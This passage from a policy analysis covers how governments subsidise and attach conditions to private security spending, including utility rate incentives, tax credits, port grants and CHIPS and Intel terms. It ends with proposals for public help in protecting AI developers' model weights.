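Michigan's utility regulator argued that the possible losses from a cyberattack were a much stronger incentive than two extra percentage points on a cheap investment. The figures above support this. They suggest that the bonus was weak, but they don't show that utilities already spend enough, because the regulator's argument doesn't account for the harm a blackout does to other people.

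Iowa's regulator worried that the bonus would encourage utilities to buy technology they didn't need. It considered the return on expenses a sufficient incentive by itself. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, also asked FERC to reconsider the bonus. The association and two California state agencies wanted to limit the return to half of a utility's eligible expenses. FERC kept the return at 100% of eligible expenses because many of them were small.

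The Ohio Consumers' Counsel wanted utilities to prove that the benefits to customers would exceed the cost. FERC considered this impractical for cybersecurity and required only that the final rates stay reasonable. It added that Congress had already decided incentives can encourage useful investment. Congress's decision determined what FERC had to do, but it isn't evidence that customers get good value.

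A reward still has some merit, because a regulator can refuse to let a utility charge for a wasteful purchase but has trouble noticing a sensible one that the utility never made. FERC pointed out that outsiders may be unable to see cybersecurity investments. A small profit could give managers a reason to propose them, provided it rewards work they would otherwise have left undone.

### The voluntariness rule

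FERC tried to limit the incentive to voluntary investments by excluding anything a utility already had to do. Reliability standards, laws, merger conditions and legal settlements count as obligations. If a system exceeds a mandatory standard, only the cost of exceeding it qualifies. A senior manager must attest that the investment is voluntary.

The investment must also be new. A utility can't claim an expense if it has been paying for much the same thing for more than three months before it applies. The three months let it respond to an urgent threat before applying, but it earns the return only on money it spends after approval.

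These rules are stricter than those for many grants. They would exclude a terminal that the law required to fence its quay and a hospital that already had the software. But like the Dutch rule for small firms, they would still allow a purchase that was already planned. A utility that has budgeted $3 million for monitoring next year could apply before starting, truthfully call the project new and voluntary, and earn $0.9 million on spending it would have made anyway.

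FERC made an exception for information-sharing programmes, so a utility that has belonged to one for years can earn a return on its future membership costs indefinitely. The California agencies objected that a member which had already paid the start-up costs needed no further encouragement. The incentive probably adds no protection in such cases. FERC replied that Congress had told it to encourage participation, but rewarding long-standing members is an expensive way to attract new ones.

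Utilities can also earn the return for meeting an approved security standard before it becomes compulsory. If a standard takes effect in 2030 and a utility complies in 2028, customers pay for two years of earlier protection, which may be worth having. But the utilities that help write the standards could gain from a later deadline. Regulators in Maryland and Pennsylvania warned about this and suggested shrinking the incentive over time, so that utilities would earn more by acting early. FERC admitted that drafters might lengthen the timetable, but said it would check whether each deadline was reasonable.

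Once a security measure becomes mandatory, a utility stops earning a return on it. The utility must remove the remaining balance from its rate base and charge it to customers as an ordinary expense. This keeps customers from paying a bonus for legal compliance, but makes the incentive less certain for utilities that invest before the measure is required.

That already matters for internal network monitoring, one of the two items on FERC's list. In June 2025 FERC approved a compulsory standard for it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) reports. The standard covers the most important grid control systems and, according to FERC (2025), those of medium importance that have a certain kind of outside network connection. FERC expects 400 organisations to file paperwork under the standard, whereas the voluntary incentive had attracted none in its first 15 months.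 Utilities can still seek the return on monitoring of systems the standard doesn't cover, or for complying early.

### Tax credits for security

A tax credit avoids most of the procedure involved in a grant. The firm buys what it needs, fills in a form and subtracts part of the cost from its tax bill. In 2008 Congress created a security tax credit for businesses that make, distribute, sell or spray agricultural chemicals. Fertiliser can be used in bombs, and thieves steal ammonia from farm suppliers to make methamphetamine. Much of the benefit of locking a tank therefore goes to people other than its owner.

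The agricultural chemicals security credit, under section 45O of the Internal Revenue Code, was worth 30% of the cost of measures such as locks, lighting, cameras, background checks and computer security. It was limited to $100,000 per site, minus any credits for that site in the previous five years, and to $2 million per business each year. It expired at the end of 2012.

Suppose a fertiliser dealer would spend $15,000 on security without the credit and $20,000 with it. The dealer gets $6,000 back, so the public pays $6,000 for $5,000 of extra protection, an additionality of about 0.83. If the dealer had planned to spend $20,000 all along, it would file an identical tax form and get the same $6,000, but additionality would be zero.

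Like other capped subsidies, the credit was a weaker incentive for big projects. A site reached the $100,000 maximum once it had spent about $333,000, so a chemical plant that already planned to spend $500,000 could claim the full amount without changing its plans.

In 2018, Maryland introduced a tax credit that offered businesses with fewer than 50 employees half the price of cybersecurity products and services from approved Maryland sellers, up to $50,000 a year. A 50% discount is large enough to change a small firm's decision. But the credit was also meant to help the state's cybersecurity industry, and that aim can conflict with improving security. If a Baltimore dentist switches from a supplier in Virginia to an equally good one in Maryland, the state pays half the bill without making the dentist's records any safer.

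Researchers could use the size limit to measure the credit's effect. Firms with 48 employees probably have much the same security needs as firms with 52, but only the smaller ones could claim the credit. If firms just below the limit spent clearly more on security than those just above it, the credit would be the likely reason, unless some firms had stayed small to qualify.

### Grants, rate incentives and tax credits compared

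| | Direct grant | Rate incentive | Tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, plus the firm's match | The utility's customers | Taxpayers, plus the firm for the rest of the cost |
| Who chooses the project | The firm proposes and an agency usually selects | The utility proposes and the regulator approves | The firm, within the tax rules |
| Who can benefit | Eligible applicants that can afford any match | Utilities with cost-based rates | Firms that owe enough tax |
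| How windfalls arise | The agency funds work the firm had already planned | The utility earns a return on planned spending | Every eligible purchase earns the credit, planned or not |

Rate incentives suit security measures that mostly protect the utility's own customers, but they are less fair when the benefits spread further. If better monitoring at one utility prevents a blackout across five states, its customers pay the full cost of the monitoring, and they can't switch to another power line. Rate incentives are also a poor way to help a utility whose customers are struggling with their bills, since the money comes from those customers.

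Tax credits can reach thousands of small firms that would never apply for a port grant, and officials can't delay a project for 20 months while they review it. But the government also can't reject a bad project or direct money to the riskiest sites.

Tax relief is also little use to a firm that is losing money, as British ministers argued in 2003, although the firm may be able to use a credit against past or future profits. A government can solve this by making the credit refundable, so that a firm with no tax bill receives cash. A refundable credit works much like a grant, except that nobody assesses the project before the firm spends the money.

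## Conditions attached to public security money

A firm that takes a grant signs a contract, rather than just filling in a form as it would for a tax credit. FEMA's *Federal Grants Management Consultant RFP Addendum 1 Attachment* (2026) includes the award letter for a World Cup grant to Florida. Accepting the award online also meant accepting the terms of five documents, including the funding notice and a general manual for preparedness grants. These documents rest on the Uniform Guidance, a set of federal regulations that GAO describes as a government-wide framework for managing grants.

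Many of these terms are meant to prevent waste, improve security or ensure that a grant adds to private spending rather than replacing it. Governments have also used grants to claim a share of a company's profits and to pursue policies unrelated to security.

### Supplanting and past budgets

The matching requirement is the easiest condition to check, because a port operator can show receipts for its half of the cost. DHS also bars recipients from using another federal grant as their share, because they would then pay nothing. But meeting the requirement doesn't show that the grant caused the project, since, as earlier sections showed, a firm that already planned to build a fence will willingly pay half of it.

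A ban on supplanting deals with this problem more directly, but it is very hard to enforce because accounts don't show what a recipient would have spent without the grant. Suppose a port police department spent $1 million of its own money on patrols last year. This year it wins a $300,000 grant and cuts its own spending to $800,000. The chief says that tax revenue fell and the city would have cut patrols to $800,000 anyway. If so, the whole grant pays for extra patrols, and *A* is 1. If the city would have kept spending $1 million, the grant added only $100,000, and *A* is about 0.3.

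To judge whether a grant replaced a city's own spending, an auditor can check, for example, whether parks and libraries took similar cuts. The US Justice Department requires the recipient to document a reason other than the grant for any fall in its own spending. This works fairly well for a city, which debates its budget in public and publishes it, but a company's managers can change their budget in private. If they expect a grant for a fence, they can leave the fence out of next year's plan and then truthfully say that the grant replaced nothing in the budget.

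A maintenance-of-effort rule requires the recipient to keep spending at least as much as it did before, which avoids the argument about intentions. Past spending is easy to observe, but it is a poor guide to what a growing company would have spent without the grant. Suppose an AI developer spent $100 million on security this year and plans to spend $200 million next year. It receives an $80 million grant on condition that its own spending does not fall below $100 million. The company cuts its own contribution to $120 million and still complies with the rule. Total spending is $200 million, as already planned, so *A* is zero.

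A rule that requires grant recipients to match last year's security budget can be too strict for a company in trouble. A terminal that has lost its biggest customer may be unable to comply, so it would have to turn down a grant it needed. For an AI developer, a better requirement might be that security spending keep pace with spending on computing. Even then, a company that had already decided to spend a larger share on security could use the grant to pay for the planned increase.

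The port programme has no maintenance-of-effort rule; DHS's 2026 notice marks it "Not Applicable". Like the programme for bus companies, the port programme does not pay for work done before the award.

### Eligible costs, audits and clawback

Rules on eligible costs prevent the most obvious waste. Port grants can't pay for office furniture, televisions, CD players, ordinary patrol cars, standard uniforms, experimental technology or general overheads. Overheads were hard to control in the telecom programme. A reviewer can easily enforce these rules by checking a budget, but that doesn't show whether equipment such as a camera is in the right place.

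The Uniform Guidance generally requires competition for larger purchases. This keeps prices down, but it works better for fences than for secret defences, because a public request for bids can reveal to attackers what a terminal is about to install. The most advanced security systems may also have only one or two suppliers.

The port grant law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping*, requires recipients to keep records and make them available to DHS, its inspector general and the head of GAO. Governments and non-profits that spend at least $1 million of federal money in a year also need an independent audit under the Uniform Guidance. This rule doesn't cover for-profit companies, so an agency that funds them has to set its own audit requirements.

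The government also keeps a financial interest in equipment bought with its grants. If a public port buys a patrol boat with a 75% grant and later sells it for $100,000, the port generally owes the granting agency $75,000. Items worth $10,000 or less are exempt. Boats were the largest category of port grants from 2021 to 2024, at $88.2 million, according to GAO. Cybersecurity projects received another $64 million, but this condition protects much less of that money because a five-year-old firewall has almost no resale value.

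When a recipient breaks the rules, the agency can withhold payments, refuse particular costs, end the grant or bar the recipient from future ones. The port law also requires DHS to recover money that a recipient misuses or doesn't spend. Refusing a claim is the simplest of these remedies when the government pays in arrears, because it hasn't yet paid out the money. Ending a grant halfway through is much less attractive, because it can leave the recipient with an unfinished fence that provides no protection.

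Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. So when an agency asks a company to certify something, even in one sentence, it may expose the company to a large legal risk.

### Security requirements and supplier bans

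To be paid from a port grant, a terminal must submit its security plan, and the Captain of the Port must find that the project corrects a weakness the Coast Guard has identified. This directs money to known problems. However, under the U.S. Code, grants can also cover the cost of complying with these plans, which are compulsory.

Applicants must also obey the maritime security regulations. A terminal with an open violation notice can lose its eligibility if it ignores the notice for 45 days, or if it loses an appeal and still doesn't comply. A terminal that pays its fine, or is still appealing, can apply. The rule therefore excludes operators that defy the Coast Guard, but not every operator with poor security, because the programme is meant to improve security.

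Other conditions vary widely in how easy they are to check. A scan can find a default password in minutes, and an annual test like the one in the Wyden–Warner bill would show whether a hospital can recover from an attack. Incident reporting, which New York requires of its hospitals, is much harder to check because an agency can't easily count unreported attacks.

Bans on foreign suppliers also differ in how far they reach into a company. DHS's port notice contains three:

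| Ban | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chinese telecom and surveillance equipment | Spending under the grant |
| Drones from certain foreign makers | Any federal money used to buy or operate them |
| LOGINK, a Chinese state logistics platform, and similar systems | Any award at all to an organisation that uses one |

A terminal could comply with the first two conditions by spending the grant on something else. But an operator that uses LOGINK for ordinary business becomes ineligible even if the grant would pay only for a gate. The average award in 2026 was due to be about $475,000, so an operator with important customers on the platform would probably give up the grant. A similar rule for AI developers could affect their choice of chips, cloud providers and investors.

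### Profit-sharing and the Intel stake

Public money can also require a company to share future gains with the government. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for semiconductor factories in the United States. The Commerce Department required companies that received more than $150 million to share some of their cash flow if it exceeded their own forecasts by an agreed margin. A company could owe at most 75% of its grant.

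This condition returned some money and also encouraged honest forecasts. A company that wants a large subsidy has a reason to forecast low profits, so that the factory looks unaffordable without help. Under profit-sharing, a low forecast makes the company more likely to owe money later. The same idea might help with security grants, but a fence doesn't produce a separate profit that can be measured.

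Intel's arrangement went much further. In August 2025 the company agreed to issue the government about 433 million new shares, nearly 10% of its stock, in return for $8.9 billion that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. About $5.7 billion of this came from CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The price was $20.47 a share, roughly 17% below the market price. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

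The deal gave taxpayers a share of any recovery at Intel. It also removed the profit-sharing and clawback terms on the $2.2 billion the company had already received, along with many of the project milestones, which had tied the money to new factories. A government that did the same with a security grant would own part of the company but have less power to make it finish the security work.

Intel's shareholders gave up a tenth of the company for money it had already been promised. Intel warned investors that government ownership could hurt its foreign sales, which made up about three-quarters of its revenue. For companies considering a public grant, the timing may matter more than the size of the stake, because they now have some reason to wonder whether the terms will change after they sign.

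Equity also has a more basic weakness as a way to pay for security. If the government pays $100 million for shares worth $100 million, the company receives an investment but no subsidy. A security project that was a bad deal for shareholders remains one, unless the company couldn't otherwise raise the cash. Shares can compensate taxpayers for their risk, but the agreement still has to require the security measures.

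The CHIPS subsidies also show how conditions can extend beyond a program's main purpose. Companies that applied for more than $150 million had to submit plans for their workers' child care. The Commerce Department argued that factories would struggle to find enough staff without child care. That is plausible, although almost any social policy could help a company recruit.

### Immigration and election conditions

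In March 2025, DHS added grant conditions that had much less to do with the grants' purpose. State and local recipients had to certify that they would help enforce federal immigration law, for example by joining operations, sharing information and briefly holding people at the federal government's request. The terms applied to grants for port security, state cybersecurity, fire departments and dams. A recipient that refused risked losing all its DHS funding.

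The acting head of FEMA had advised against putting such conditions on disaster grants and fire departments. DHS imposed them anyway, and twenty states and the District of Columbia sued. DHS argued that immigration enforcement was part of its national security mission. It also said it had decided not to apply the conditions to 40 of the programmes in the case, although its standard terms still included them.

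Federal judge William Smith struck down the conditions that September in *Memorandum and Order* (2025). He found that DHS had not given a reasoned explanation for them and that they had no proper connection to what the grants paid for, except in a few programmes such as one for border security. States could not realistically turn down billions of dollars for disasters and public safety. He also found terms such as "joint operations" so vague that a state could not tell whether it was complying.

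DHS then put the conditions back into the states' award letters, adding that they would take effect if a higher court lifted the ruling. In *Order granting motion to enforce judgment* (Smith, 2025), the judge called this a "ham-handed attempt to bully the states" and gave DHS seven days to remove the language.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Noem* describes a second lawsuit, over cuts of 11% to 79% in some states' counterterrorism and emergency grants. DHS also shortened the grants from three years to one, after states had planned their projects around the longer period. It then withheld the money until states certified their populations excluding people the government had deported, though only the federal government had the number of deportees.

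A second federal judge ruled for the states in December 2025 and ordered DHS to restore the original amounts. FEMA moved the deadline for accepting the corrected awards to late February 2026, about five months after the original award letters. The states could not plan with confidence for much of that time, and a few months of uncertainty could be enough for a small police department to lose a grant-funded analyst.

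The government has since dropped both appeals. In May, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Protects Critical Homeland Security Funding from Politically Motivated Cut* (2026) announced the end of the case over the amounts. According to ILRC's *Illinois and Others Sued FEMA for Immigration Enforcement Demands for Funding*, the government dropped its appeal over the immigration conditions on September 1, 2026, which leaves that injunction in force.

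CBS News' *25 states sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration of withholding funding* reported in July 2026 on a new lawsuit over funding conditions related to immigration and elections. In September, cities and counties in Ohio, Texas and Tennessee won a separate case over election rules. Klasfeld (2026), in *Trump can’t hold terror funds ‘hostage’ to coerce election reforms*, reported that FEMA would have withheld 20% of their counterterrorism grants unless they checked voters' citizenship against a federal database, used hand-marked paper ballots and audited results by hand. The judge held that Congress had not authorised the grant programme for that purpose.

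In October, twenty states and the District of Columbia told the Rhode Island court that DHS was still tying grants to immigration enforcement, according to Law360's *States Say DHS Tying Grants To Immigration Agenda, Again*. The 2026 port programme is milder. Its 20% scoring bonus now covers five priorities, one of which is border enforcement, including cooperation with immigration detention requests. A terminal operator can earn the same bonus with a cybersecurity project, so the priority puts little pressure on private firms. A port police force that does not want to work with immigration officers can also earn it in other ways.

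### Limits for states and for private firms

The US Constitution lets Congress attach conditions to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court said that conditions must serve the general welfare, be clear enough for a state to know what it is agreeing to, and relate to the purpose of the funding. In a 2012 health care case, the Court struck down a condition that left states with no real choice, calling the threatened loss of existing funds "economic dragooning".

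The rule against coercion protects states because they are governments with their own powers. Congress can regulate a private company directly, so a company would probably fail if it argued that a grant was too generous to refuse. A court might therefore uphold a condition on a terminal operator that it would reject for a state such as Illinois.

Companies still have some protection, because an agency needs legal authority for its conditions and a reasonable explanation for them, whoever receives the money. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, placed the immigration ruling in a long line of decisions against conditions that Congress had never approved. Companies can make the same argument, but it fails if Congress writes the condition into law. Courts also expect the terms of federal funding to give private recipients fair notice of what they could be liable for.

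The First Amendment also limits these conditions. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a rule that made private groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive money for fighting HIV and AIDS. The government can choose what it pays for, but it can't use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. By that reasoning, a grant to protect an AI developer's model weights could require tests of its locks and networks, but a clause that stopped its executives from criticising government policy would be much harder to defend.

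Enforcing these rights takes time, and a company may first have to argue about where to sue. In both cases about state grants, the government claimed that the dispute belonged in a special court for financial claims. The judges disagreed, but a company that loses a grant could face the same argument while its security project is unfinished.

### A grant agreement for an AI developer

An agreement to help protect model weights could borrow conditions from most of the programmes above:

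| Condition | What it might require | Why a developer might object |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Outside specialists try to steal a set of dummy weights every year | The resulting report would be a guide for real thieves |
| Personnel vetting | Background checks on everyone who can reach the weights | Checks are slow, and many leading researchers are foreign citizens |
| Reporting | Notice of a serious breach within 72 hours | A leak could bring lawsuits and alarm investors |
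| Inspection | Access to data centres, equipment and security records | Officials might see trade secrets or customers' information |

Testing is probably the most valuable of these conditions, because a security plan can contain every required element and still fail. If a test team steals the dummy weights, it has found a real weakness. The tests would need to continue after the final payment, since a developer could otherwise relax its defences once it had the money. Their usefulness also depends on who sees the results. A developer might accept a detailed report to a small group of cleared officials but refuse one that went to several agencies and congressional committees.

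Vetting could be the most burdensome condition. If the government required security clearances, which are generally only for US citizens, some developers would have to deny important researchers access to their models. Company-run background checks would exclude fewer people but would be easier for a foreign intelligence service to defeat. The agreement could limit strict vetting to the few engineers who can copy a complete set of weights.

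A developer would weigh the grant against the full cost of these conditions. It would refuse $50 million if slower hiring and extra inspections would cost it $60 million. A very rich developer can afford to refuse even a grant worth more than the conditions cost. The companies most eager to accept might be those that already met the requirements, so the grant would mostly pay for protection that existed anyway. Stricter terms can therefore either increase or reduce additionality, the protection that would not exist without the grant.

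The developer also has to guess what the government will want next, and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gives it reason to worry. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

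The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designation as arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A buyer has a fair interest in knowing that a supplier can't change or restrict a system that soldiers depend on, and the supplier has a fair interest in deciding what it sells.

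Courts have split on the two designations, which were made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling stands for now. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said the Pentagon had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive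 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

This dispute was over a purchase contract, so it is imperfect evidence about grants. The Pentagon was buying a product and had to decide whether the product met its needs, whereas a security grant would leave the developer's products with the developer. But the consequences for Anthropic went beyond losing one contract, and followed a disagreement about how the government could use its models, not a theft or a breach. A developer that opened its data centres to inspectors would give more information and influence to a government that might later want something else.

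An agreement could reduce this risk by listing every condition at the start, limiting inspections to the systems the grant helped protect, and letting the developer repay the money and leave. Those terms would bind only the agency that signed them. They would not stop another department from using a different law, so a developer with large government contracts might still decide that it is safer not to apply.

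## Proposals to share the cost of protecting AI model weights

Most proposals to help AI developers protect their weights would have the government pay for research that every developer could use, or lend developers its own hackers and investigators. A few would help pay for equipment inside a company, as port grants do. Developers already buy some of these things and can't buy others at any price, so the additionality of this help varies widely.

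Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat developers' security as a national security responsibility and not "a private business decision". Their argument addresses who should decide how much protection is enough, but not who should pay for it.

### Nevo's security sprint

Nevo's 2025 proposal lists in detail what public money could buy. It begins with two reasons why AI developers buy too little security: some of the harm falls on outsiders, and developers are under pressure to keep up with rivals. As an example of harm to outsiders, Nevo describes a foreign state planting a hidden backdoor in an American model to use in a war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it.

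One argument for giving all developers a free tool is that it puts none of them at a disadvantage to rivals, whereas a developer that buys the same tool has less money for research.

Nevo does not ask developers to move to SL5 now. The aim is "optionality", meaning that the tools would be ready if models became important enough to need them. The government could later require developers to use the tools, pay them to, or leave it to them. Nevo argues that preparing the tools would not by itself slow AI development. The White House would coordinate the work over two or three years, but each part could start alone:

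| What public money would buy | Who would fund or run it |
|---|---|
| Methods for finding flaws in developers' code | National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA |
| Automatic rewriting of unsafe software, and mathematical proofs that programs behave as intended | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Transfer of military anti-tamper technology to commercial chips | Small-business research grants, or agencies that license the technology |
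| New hardware that resists physical attack | National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA |
| Test sites for attacking AI hardware | CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department |
| A map of the suppliers of AI hardware and software | Commerce Department |
| Screening of staff with sensitive access | CISA and the Pentagon's vetting agency |
| Guidance and technical help on access controls | CISA and CAISI |
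| Simulated attacks every quarter | NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA |
| Warnings about foreign threats | Intelligence agencies |

Nevo also suggests a reserve of critical AI components, similar to the national oil reserve. This could be an expensive form of insurance, because chips lose value in storage much faster than oil does.

The non-profit SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its draft rules, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrate on work that takes years to plan, such as buildings and chips. Six months is fast for a new security system, but the system offers no protection until it is activated, and a thief would have plenty of time to steal the weights before then. Somebody therefore has to notice the need early.

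### What governments have adopted so far

The US government has since put several AI security policies into force, but they mostly offer testing, advice and closer contact with intelligence agencies. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, directed the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, including protection against theft. Contractors may be able to recover some of the cost of meeting these requirements through their prices, which would be an indirect form of cost-sharing.

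Executive Order 14409 followed in June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it sets up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. Developers that take part give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before selected partners get them. The assessment does not measure how well developers protect their models.

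The same month, President Trump issued a memo directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries, and directing the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

By October, the White House had reached an accord with six frontier developers and set up a task force to carry it out. The Director of National Intelligence may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). If CISA remains absent, other agencies might have to take over the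 role Nevo's plan gives it in software audits, hardware tests, staff screening and access controls.

None of these policies appears to offer a developer a grant, match or tax credit for its own security equipment. Other measures were still only proposals when they were reported:

- A House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). As with the state cybersecurity grants, authorisation alone provides no money.
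- A discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) has a section on governing frontier AI, which also covers CAISI.
- An amendment on the House Rules Committee (2026) website lists unauthorised copying of model weights among the dangers it addresses.
- A bipartisan Senate bill would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

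DARPA and NSF have started AI Forge, a research programme that connects universities with companies and officials on AI problems in national security. It began by asking universities what they could offer, and it is unclear whether the programme covers protecting model weights. Britain funds an AI Security Institute, whose main work is testing advanced models. This testing can help a government decide how well a developer should guard a model, but it doesn't fund the developer's security.

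### RAND's four approaches

American policy in 2026 therefore relies heavily on voluntary cooperation, which Mitch and colleagues rated lowest for security when they compared four approaches for RAND in 2025:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval required before federal agencies can use a model | Medium | Medium | Medium |
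| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Light |

Mitch and colleagues expect voluntary help to benefit only particular areas and the companies that choose to take part, because it imposes no obligations. The industry body under discussion since October would move policy towards certification. Elsewhere in the report, Mitch and colleagues call the burden of certification moderate, which seems more realistic for a scheme with outside audits.

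Enforced standards would cost taxpayers the least per developer, because the companies would pay for the equipment. In the illustrative version, fines start at $100,000 for missing paperwork and $10 million for the worst failures, which might also incur another $5 million a day until the developer fixes the problem. A cap might limit the total to 2% of annual revenue. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $400 million, which could justify substantial spending on security.

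Federal approval would work through procurement. A model that handles Secret or Top Secret data would need the equivalent of SL5. The government would pay to protect its own copy through the contract price, but a spy could still steal the weights if the developer kept another copy in an ordinary commercial data centre.

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people between January and March 2025, and relatively few of them were current employees of AI developers. Some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. The seven regimes they studied were all American, and each reflected the politics of its time. The ranking is plausible, since a company is more likely to obey a law than a suggestion, but the interviews can't show how much extra security a law would bring.

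### What developers already do, and what SL5 might cost

Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to tell what defences they have, let alone what they plan to buy. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, SL5 Task Force co-leader Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have started on SL4, while some were much further behind. Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3.

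The two estimates differ less than they seem to, because a company can have many SL3 measures in place and still not meet SL3 overall. Both are more than a year old, and developers have had strong reasons to improve their security since then.

Developers' public commitments give another rough baseline. When Nevo wrote in 2025, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic had gone further with ASL-3, its standard for more dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this standard, which covers theft by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and states that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic expected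 to need a higher standard later against theft by states. The same review scored Anthropic at 10% on whether it set measurable security thresholds for each level of risk.

A company's promises about security don't reliably predict what it will spend. It may buy more security than it promised, but Mitch and colleagues warn that it may also break a voluntary promise that gets in the way of its business.

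Cost estimates are even vaguer. Nevo estimates that building full-scale, government-owned SL5 data centres would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. That seems to include the chips and power equipment that any data centre needs, so the extra cost of security would be smaller. The estimate is also little help in working out the cost of upgrading one existing company. Thiergart and colleagues do give figures for the attacker, who might spend up to $1 billion and have the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years. A defender need not spend as much, since blocking one route can be much cheaper than finding it, but small grants are unlikely to make much difference against such an attacker.

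### Research that every developer could use

Suppose a new method of checking AI software would cost $60 million to develop and save each of five developers $20 million. Together they would save $100 million, but none would pay the $60 million alone. If the government pays for the research and publishes the method, all $60 million may be new spending, in which case *A* is 1. But *A* is 0 if the developers would otherwise have split the cost at $12 million each.

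Developers cooperate to some extent. The SL5 Task Force has a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, and security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft standard. But designing a chip together would cost far more than writing a standard, and rivals may be slow to agree on who pays.

Confidential computing keeps data isolated and protected while a processor uses it, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine should not be able to read a model's weights. Chipmakers already sell chips that support it, but Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had used it at the scale needed to train and run frontier models. They recommended public funding for large-scale tests and basic research.

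Thiergart and colleagues identify two remaining gaps: some of the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs do not try to stop physical attacks. Banks and hospitals that rent computing probably want protection from other people's software much more than from physical tampering by spies. Public money is therefore more likely to add something if it is spent on physical protection than on features that ordinary customers already want.

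Nevo suggests the Small Business Innovation Research programme as one way to bring military anti-tamper technology into commercial chips. Wallsten found an *A* of 0 for that programme. Licensing the military technology directly to companies may work better, since their own research can't give them access to what the government keeps secret.

Common standards are a cheaper kind of shared research. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 security measures with existing standards and found no detailed standard for several of them, such as limits on how fast data can leave a system. In 2025, Anthropic asked the government to write technical standards for confidential computing. A company can write its own standards, but it can't make competitors follow them. The usual process for setting standards is slow, and if officials rush it, they may lock in a weak method before anyone has found a better one.

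### Help that only a government can give

The quarterly test attacks Nevo proposes would use break-ins, deception of staff and previously unknown software flaws. Commercial testers can do some of this, but they can't fully imitate an attack by a major intelligence agency. An NSA test would therefore not replace one that a developer would have bought anyway, because nobody sells an equivalent.

The test could still crowd out private spending. If a government exercise costs $5 million and the developer cancels a $2 million contract with commercial testers, *A* is 0.6. An agreement could require the developer to keep running its own tests. The agencies also have to be willing to use their best methods. The NSA might hold back some secret flaws because they lose their value once a defender spots them. Passing the test would then show only that the developer had withstood a weaker attack.

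Quality is also an issue with intelligence about foreign threats. Some of the people Mitch and colleagues interviewed said that government warnings were not always relevant or usable and that they had to deal with too many agencies. A security team that receives more reports than it can read may miss an important one. The government also needs information from developers, but CNAS (2025), an American think tank, expected voluntary sharing to become less adequate as the disadvantages of openness grew.

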